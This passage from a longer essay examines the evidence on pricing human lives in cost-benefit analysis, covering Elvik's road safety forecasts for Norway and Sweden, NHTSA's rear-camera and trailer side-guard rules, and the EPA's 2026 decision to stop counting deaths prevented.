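The identified victim effect has turned out to be weaker than those first experiments suggested. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. This means that roughly 52 or 53 in every hundred people who saw an identified victim would give more than the median amount, compared with 47 or 48 who saw statistics. The effect was clearer when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the pooled results and found signs that journals had favoured positive findings. They then repeated two of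 the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect, as people offered much the same amount whether they read about one girl or millions of children.

The replication used imaginary donations, so real donors might behave differently, and it didn't repeat the experiment with arithmetic problems. But that experiment was small, and its reported result was that calculation weakens an effect that didn't appear in a much larger study. It is poor evidence that arithmetic makes people callous. A photograph of one child probably does move some donors a little, but we can infer hardly anything from that about a transport department.

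None of these studies tested people in the kind of job Kelman worried about. The jurors saw one case and the donors gave away a few dollars, while an engineer may use a VSL for thirty years. No experiment followed such people to see whether they came to care less about victims than colleagues who didn't use the figure. They might, just as some surgeons and soldiers grow used to death, although surgeons do so without putting a price on lives. There is a little evidence the other way. American road safety officials used $3 million per death in Viscusi's first experiments, about $6 million in today's prices, and their department now uses $14.2 million. Better wage data and rising incomes explain much of the increase, so it doesn't show how officials feel about victims, but the official value of a life has at least not fallen with long use.

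### A bias, or something the price leaves out

Viscusi mostly regards the public's anger as a bias. He discusses a 1997 case over the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old boy who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court later overturned. Viscusi points out in *Corporate risk analysis* that jurors in such a case weigh a child's death against 50 cents. The company had to decide before anyone knew which of millions of latches would matter, and it could have strengthened many other parts for 50 cents each.

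On this view, officials should help people see the choice as it looked beforehand. The mock jurors who heard how earlier studies had improved doors and stability controls were somewhat less punitive, which suggests that explanation can help. But three-quarters of them still wanted to punish the company. They may have been biased too, or had a reason that the explanation didn't address.

When people refuse a trade-off, their reason isn't always clear. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) used 22 scenarios to separate choices that people find taboo from those they only find difficult or confusing. Someone who can't imagine a risk of 1 in 100,000 needs a better explanation, but someone who thinks a company had no right to impose the risk already understands the question.

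The best evidence that a price can leave out part of what people care about comes from an insecticide survey that Viscusi also describes. Shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle that cut their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered a discount on a bottle that raised the risk by the same amount, almost nobody would take it at any price. When the added risk was reduced to 1 in 10,000, 77% still refused, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Dividing each sum by its change in risk gives about $2,100 per injury avoided and $28,600 per injury added, a nearly fourteenfold difference.

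Viscusi isn't sure how to interpret this. If shoppers exaggerate any new danger, officials should ignore the difference. If losing safety they already had is a real loss beyond the risk itself, the standard VSL undervalues it. Viscusi accepts that the VSL may be a minimum when a company's product turns out to be defective. There is also an economic reason to use a higher figure, since people who worry a lot about safety can avoid a dangerous job or buy a sturdier car, but can't avoid a defect nobody has told them about.

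This would explain why the Pinto still makes people angry after someone corrects the story about the memo. Its buyers thought they were getting a normally safe small car, and Ford never offered them a better tank for a few dollars more, though Schlossberger notes that it could have. Drivers on the undivided road can at least see that there is no barrier. A department that tells them so and publishes the cost and the two expected deaths may still face the kind of outrage Robert met when he hesitated over Johnny. But it hasn't hidden the danger from them, and much of the case for treating their anger as evidence of a missing value depends on the danger being hidden.

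## Whether counting and pricing deaths saves lives in practice

A highway department that angers people by publishing its price for a death should at least be able to prevent more deaths, by moving money from expensive safety measures to cheap ones. This works only if many cheap measures are still unused and governments act on the calculation.

### Elvik's forecasts for Norway and Sweden

Rune Elvik, who warned that Vision Zero could cause more deaths than it prevented, has also estimated how many deaths cost-benefit analysis could prevent. *The economics of road safety* (Elvik, 2008) describes three such studies of Norway and one of Sweden. In the 1999 Norwegian study, analysts listed 59 measures that might still improve safety and estimated the costs and benefits of each, including effects on travel time and the environment. They then forecast the number of road deaths in 2012 under several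 policies. Under the policy Elvik calls "maximum efficiency", the government expands each measure until doing more of it would cost more than the extra benefits are worth. The Swedish study of 2000 used much the same method.

| Road deaths per year | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| When the analysts made the forecast | 300 | 554 |
| In 2012 with no measures | 372 | 613 |
| In 2012 with existing policy | 338 | 528 |
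| In 2012 with maximum efficiency | 189 | 316 |
| In 2012 with a Vision Zero programme | 154 | 230 |

Elvik (2003), in *How would setting policy priorities according to cost-benefit analyses affect the provision*, wrote that measures worth their cost could prevent 50 to 60% of the current number of road deaths, compared with 10 to 15% under existing policy. The toll itself would fall by less. The Norwegian programme would prevent 183 deaths, equal to 61% of the current 300, but from a toll that would otherwise rise to 372. Deaths would therefore fall from 300 to 189, or by 37%. In Sweden they would fall by 43%.

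These are still big reductions, and Elvik found that existing budgets would cover them if governments stopped paying for measures that fail the test. Tengs and Graham claimed something similar for American spending, but Elvik's claim is easier to believe because a road authority can move money between its own schemes.

In the same table, the Vision Zero programme saves 35 more Norwegians and 86 more Swedes a year than maximum efficiency does, at a higher cost. Pricing deaths would have saved more lives than existing policy did, but fewer than a government that seriously pursued and funded a goal of zero deaths.

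Deaths then fell further than Elvik had forecast, although neither government adopted the whole programme. Norway averaged about 167 road deaths a year from 2011 to 2013, and Sweden about 288. The other two Norwegian studies also forecast too many deaths. The 1984 study forecast 350 deaths in 1993 with maximum efficiency, and the average for 1992 to 1994 was 296. The 2007 study forecast 138 deaths in 2020 under its best policy, and 108 people died in 2019, before the pandemic reduced traffic.

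Elvik thinks the 1984 study had some influence, since Norway later spent more on small engineering improvements and police enforcement. But a recession stopped traffic from growing between 1990 and 1993, and in the 2000s cars became safer, people drove more slowly and more of them wore seat belts, so nobody can credit cost-benefit analysis with the gap between 338 deaths and 189. The measures might still have saved additional lives, but fewer than forecast, because a measure that cuts deaths by 10% saves half as many people for the same money if the toll is half what the analysts expected.

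### The range of sensible answers

Safety measures also get in each other's way. A speed camera can't save a driver whose car already keeps to the limit. In Elvik (2014), in *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, the example is three measures that would cut accidents by 30%, 40% and 50% if each were used alone. Adding these gives 120%, which is impossible. The usual method multiplies the shares of accidents that remain:

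combined reduction = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%

Even this assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Elvik's more cautious formula raises the product to the power of the smallest remaining share, here 0.5, and gives 54%. For a full list of Norwegian measures, simple addition gave 164 deaths prevented out of 236 a year, while the two formulas gave 120 and 108. Little evidence supports the cautious formula, but adding up separate estimates certainly overstates how many deaths the measures would prevent.

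The best programme also depends on the value placed on a life. Elvik worked it out for Norway at three values that he thought the research could support equally well. At 15 million kroner per death prevented, the best programme would leave 157 road deaths a year, and at 60 million it would leave 103. Elvik calls it an illusion that anyone can determine the best level precisely. Yet even the lowest value, half the one a government commission recommended, justified preventing a third of the deaths.

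Newspapers debate the price of a life, but other assumptions that are rarely debated outside ministries, such as how many years of benefits to count, can also decide whether a scheme goes ahead. Elvik considered 119 junctions that engineers could turn into roundabouts for about 5 million kroner each. Under Norway's official rules, which counted 25 years of benefits and discounted them at 4.5% a year, none was worth converting. The commission had proposed counting 40 years, discounting at 4%, and assuming that traffic and the value of safety would each grow by 1.5% a year. Under those rules, the benefits at the best junction more than doubled, to 10.1 million kroner, and 18 junctions were worth converting.

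Better counting can help even if nobody sets a price. Elvik reports that Norwegian authorities chose places with unusually low accident rates for treatment almost as often as places with unusually high ones. Recorded accidents are a poor guide at a single junction, because most junctions have none in a typical period. Elvik recommends combining them with the number that a statistical model predicts from traffic and layout:

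expected accidents = weight × predicted number + (1 − weight) × recorded number

Suppose the prediction has a weight of 0.7 and the recorded count has a weight of 0.3. A busy junction with a prediction of 1.5 accidents and none recorded has an expected number of 1.05. A quiet junction with a prediction of 0.5 and one recorded accident has an expected number of 0.65. The busy junction should get the money, even though the accident happened at the quiet one and the people living near it are probably the ones writing to the council.

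The European Commission's *Promising road safety measures based on cost-benefit analyses* lists 39 out of 45 measures that passed a cost-benefit test in Norway, although critics sometimes claim that hardly any safety measures do. Many of the best were new safety features in cars, which Norway had no power to require. In Elvik's 1984 study, vehicle features accounted for one of the 93 deaths that maximum efficiency would prevent, compared with 91 out of 147 in the 2007 study. Without the features that needed international agreement, the forecast for 2020 rose from 138 deaths to 171. One such feature warns or slows drivers who exceed the speed limit, and the European Union has required a version of it in all new cars since July 2024.

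### Which roads governments build

Norway and Sweden both calculate a benefit-cost ratio for large road schemes, which is the value of a scheme's benefits divided by its cost. *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) compared these ratios with the schemes each country chose. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect the choice. Swedish civil servants favoured schemes with high ratios, but politicians gave the ratios little weight, and only for small projects. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong support.

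The researchers also measured how much of the possible gain each group achieved:

selection efficiency = (gain from actual choice − gain from random choice) ÷ (gain from best choice − gain from random choice)

Someone who chose projects at random would score about zero on average. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden's Transport Sector*, report that the Swedish officials scored 61% and the Norwegians close to zero. Sweden's politicians scored below zero, which is worse than the average for random choice.

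A low benefit-cost ratio doesn't prove that politicians chose badly, because they may have goals that the ratio leaves out. Most planned Norwegian road projects cost more than their benefits are worth, and *Explaining low economic return on road investments. New evidence from Norway* (Halse and Fridstrøm, 2019) traces much of the variation in their ratios to geography. Roads in mountainous, coastal or remote areas tend to have worse ratios. When transport officials proposed projects for 2014 to 2023, the fifth of the population living in the least central places would have received the most investment. Norwegians may well want to keep remote villages alive, but a minister who chooses a mountain tunnel for that reason ought to know what else the money could have done. *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016) starts from the finding that the ratio is virtually unrelated to whether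 a road enters the national plan.

Comparing ratios with choices can also miss earlier effects on how planners design projects. Andersson and colleagues think that Swedish planners "trim" proposals, cutting costs without losing much benefit, because they know somebody will calculate a ratio. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, studied Sweden's plan for 2010 to 2021, and their later results suggest that officials used the ratios mainly to reject bad projects, not to rank good ones. The calculation can also help opponents of a large project. Three studies found that a Swedish high-speed railway would cost more than it was worth, and successive governments put off the decision while the estimated price quadrupled from around 100 billion kronor. A new government stopped the planning in 2022. On the other hand, ministers added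 a 15-billion-kronor package for Gothenburg to the national plan at the last minute, although its costs exceeded its benefits, and it displaced several other projects.

None of this shows how many lives the ratios save, because most of the benefits of a typical road or railway come from faster and more reliable journeys. A ministry that always chose the projects with the highest ratios might build motorways around cities before fixing dangerous country roads. Norway ignored the ratios and Sweden's officials followed them, yet the two countries share the lowest road death rate in Europe. Two countries are weak evidence, but speed limits, safer cars and policing probably affect the death toll far more than whether a ministry chooses new roads by ratio.

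### When the forecasts are wrong

Governments may have good reason to distrust the figures they get. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Roads cost 24% more than planned on average, railways 40% more, and dams nearly twice as much. Traffic on new roads was 4% below the forecast, but railways had 34% fewer passengers than expected. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis done before a project starts is "worse than worthless", because it misleads people who think it is informing them.

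That claim is too strong for roads. Dividing the ratio of actual to forecast cost by the ratio of actual to forecast traffic (1.24 ÷ 0.96) suggests that forecasters overstate a road's benefit-cost ratio by about 29%. A road forecast to return $2 per dollar spent would then return about $1.55 and still be worth building, while a railway with the same forecast would return about 94 cents. If officials apply the same test to both, they will build too many railways and overestimate the lives they save, since some people expected to take the train may still be driving.

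In the crash barrier example, a 24% overrun would raise the cost from $20 million to $24.8 million, or $12.4 million for each of the two deaths prevented. The barrier would still pass at the official American value of $14.2 million. It would fail only if the overrun exceeded 42%.

Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, raises the more basic objection that the data cover construction costs and the number of users in the first year, but not what a project was worth over its lifetime, so they can't show that it did more harm than good. In Välilä's simulations, errors as large as those in the data did not necessarily lead to a net loss. The data also contain no deaths, so they can't show how well engineers predict the number of people a barrier will save.

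Costs can overrun even when every estimate is honest. Suppose ten schemes will each cost $100 million, and engineers' estimates range from $80 million to $120 million. A ministry that picks the scheme with the $80 million estimate will pay 25% more than it expected. Britain tries to correct for this by raising early estimates to allow for optimism, and Norway sends its largest projects to outside reviewers. Sweden asks experts to concentrate on the least certain costs. Andersson and colleagues see little sign that this method has worked, since the estimate for one big railway rose from 35 to 55 billion kronor.

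The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an expert panel's report published in May, calls the method that British officials use "sophisticated and state of the art" and advises against making it more detailed. The panel was much less happy with how people use it. Costs get little scrutiny, and some estimates relied on extremely old information. Officials are supposed to compare several designs, but witnesses said that usually no more than one reaches the full appraisal. By then it is too late to ask whether a slower, cheaper road would have been better, even though that choice directly affects how many people die.

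The panel also found wide differences in benefit-cost ratios between areas of spending, such as road and rail. Government objectives explain part of the difference, but the panel still thinks it shows a loss of efficiency. The size of the loss depends on the last scheme to get money in one area and the first to miss out in another. If £10 million brings £15 million of benefits in the first case and would bring £40 million in the second, moving it gains £25 million. Some of that gain would be lives saved, but the review doesn't estimate how many. It also reports a view that the final decision-makers may give the appraisal little or no weight.

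### Rear-view cameras and side guards

American regulators have sometimes acted against a calculation available to them. In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a paediatrician on Long Island, reversed his car in the driveway and killed his two-year-old son, Cameron. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Cameron that required NHTSA, the road safety agency, to improve drivers' view behind their cars. NHTSA issued the final rule in 2014, three years after the deadline and after safety groups had sued. It required a rear-view camera in every new car from May 2018.

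NHTSA estimated that reversing cars and other light vehicles killed about 210 people a year, nearly a third of them under five. It expected a rule requiring backup cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. A camera and screen would cost about $140 a car, or about $45 if the car already had a screen. Counting each injury as a fraction of a death, the agency estimated a cost of $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life saved. The official value of a statistical life was then $9.1 million, so the rule failed the cost-benefit test.

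The agency cited benefits it hadn't priced. Many of the victims were too young to protect themselves, and the driver was often a parent or grandparent. The value of a statistical life covers only people's own risk, so it leaves out the suffering of a parent who has killed their own child. To justify the rule, this and the other unpriced benefits had to be worth at least $6.8 million per life, and perhaps as much as $17.2 million. Valuing a parent's being spared that suffering at $6.8 million doesn't seem absurd, though nobody can say exactly what it is worth.

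A camera also makes parking easier. At the official value of a life, the safety benefits covered between about a third and just over half of the cost, leaving roughly $60 to $90 on a car that needed a full system. Plenty of drivers would pay that for convenience alone. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations while NHTSA was working on the rule, later argued that such benefits could plausibly have made the rule worthwhile. If so, the calculation failed because it left out benefits, some as ordinary as easier parking.

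The rule is a fair example of Graham's "soft" test, in which officials may override the total if they explain why. Almost any rule can pass this test if officials can appeal to unpriced benefits without saying how large those benefits must be. Calculating the amount needed, as above, at least lets others judge whether it is believable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, later found that cameras reduced reversing crashes reported to the police by about 17%. Deaths in such crashes are too rare for that figure to show how many children's lives the rule has saved.

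The argument over side guards on lorries is about the number of deaths. When a car hits the side of a trailer, it can slide underneath, and the trailer's edge comes through the windscreen at head height, where the car's bumper and crumple zone are no help. A strong side guard stops the car. In 2023 NHTSA estimated that guards on new trailers would eventually save about 17 lives a year, at a yearly cost of $970 million to $1.2 billion. Counting injuries as well, it put the cost per life saved at $73.5 million to $103.7 million.

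IIHS estimates that the guards would save between 159 and 217 lives a year. Its estimate is higher than NHTSA's partly because NHTSA counted no benefit in crashes above 40 miles per hour, the speed at which guards had passed tests, while IIHS expects them to help in some faster crashes. NHTSA may also have started with too few deaths, because police reports often don't record that a car went under a trailer.

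On the agency's count, the guards fail a cost-benefit test even if officials double the value of a life to $28.4 million. On the institute's count, they cost about $4.5 million to $7.5 million per death prevented, without counting injuries, and pass easily at $14.2 million. The result depends much more on how many people die under trailers, and how many of them a guard would save, than on the value assigned to a life. Crash tests and better police records could help to settle those numbers.

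Because the agency published its reasoning, the institute and families who have lost someone this way could see which crashes it had left out. The families have little reason to like the agency's figures, but if officials had simply called side guards impractical, their critics would have had nothing as specific to correct.

### An agency stops counting

The Environmental Protection Agency did not put a dollar value on the health benefits of its January 2026 gas turbine rule. It also stopped estimating how many deaths the rule would prevent, though it still estimated the tons of pollution. The change covers ozone and the fine particles that travel deep into the lungs, two of the deadliest kinds of air pollution.

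The agency's stated reason was false precision. It argued that giving single figures "leads the public to believe the Agency has a better understanding" than it has, and said it would put no money value on these benefits until it was confident enough in its modelling. It also doubted that cleaning air that already meets national standards brings reliable benefits, and it objected to counting deaths prevented by reducing one pollutant as a benefit of a rule on another.

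Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject all of these arguments. Bryan Hubbell led the team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is defending his own work, but the reply is detailed. The software produces a range as well as a central estimate for each figure. For deaths from fine particles, the agency often gave two estimates from different studies and warned readers not to average them. Costs are uncertain too, because companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Yet the turbine analysis contains only six lines on that uncertainty, along with an acknowledgment that its costs might be too high.

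Hubbell and Krupnick cite expert panels which found that the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between fine-particle exposure and deaths, with no safe threshold. In that case, removing a given amount of fine particles prevents about as many deaths where the air is fairly clean as where it is dirty. They also say that a rule's "co-benefits" are simply benefits. The same principle led Graham to count the motorists who died because fuel-economy rules made cars lighter. A regulator who has to count the deaths a rule unintentionally causes should also count any it unintentionally prevents.

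The complaint about false precision has some merit. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it said this would prevent "up to 4,500 premature deaths" in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Most readers will remember the 4,500 and the $77 and forget the "up to". The solution is to give a range instead of a single figure. Elvik recommends this for road safety, even though he also thinks precise answers are an illusion.

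A wide range of estimates can also be enough to decide whether a standard is worthwhile. Nearly all of the $77 in benefits per dollar of cost comes from deaths prevented. If the agency cut its value of a life by 80%, the largest correction that critics of wage studies have proposed, about $15 in benefits would remain for each dollar of cost. The standard would then fail the cost-benefit test only if the estimate of deaths prevented were also badly wrong.

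The turbine rule that followed was weaker than the one the agency had proposed in 2024, when it still counted the deaths. This doesn't show that removing the numbers led to more deaths, because the leaders who removed them had come into office wanting fewer rules. In March 2025, ten months earlier, the agency had announced 31 actions to reconsider or undo environmental policies. In November 2025 it asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 limit on fine particles. Officials may have already decided to loosen the turbine rule and dropped the numbers because they were embarrassing. In that case, the rule would have been weak even if the agency had kept counting deaths.

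Earlier changes have the same problem, because the numbers and the policy changed together each time. In the first Trump administration, the agency left important health benefits out of some analyses, including those of its rules on power plants. The Biden administration put them back and tightened the rules. The law also complicates the comparison, because the agency may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so a large benefit figure could never have been its legal reason for choosing one. To isolate the effect of the numbers, a researcher would need the same officials to decide on similar rules with and without the numbers, and no administration has any reason to arrange that.

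Outsiders can still do part of the work, because Hubbell's software is free for anyone to use. But officials don't have to respond to a university's estimate as they do to the agency's own figure, and the estimate may come out after the decision.

The philosophers and lawyers who oppose putting a price on life have no reason to welcome the change. Kelman objected to dollar values but accepted "modest efforts" to estimate costs and benefits, and estimating the deaths prevented is a modest effort. Heinzerling complained that Tengs's league tables compared full costs with only some of the benefits of controlling pollution. The turbine analysis has a more extreme version of this fault, because it gives costs in dollars but benefits only in tons of pollution. If the agency had thought the problem was pricing, it could have listed the expected deaths beside the cost without converting one into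 the other, as RAND did in 1950.
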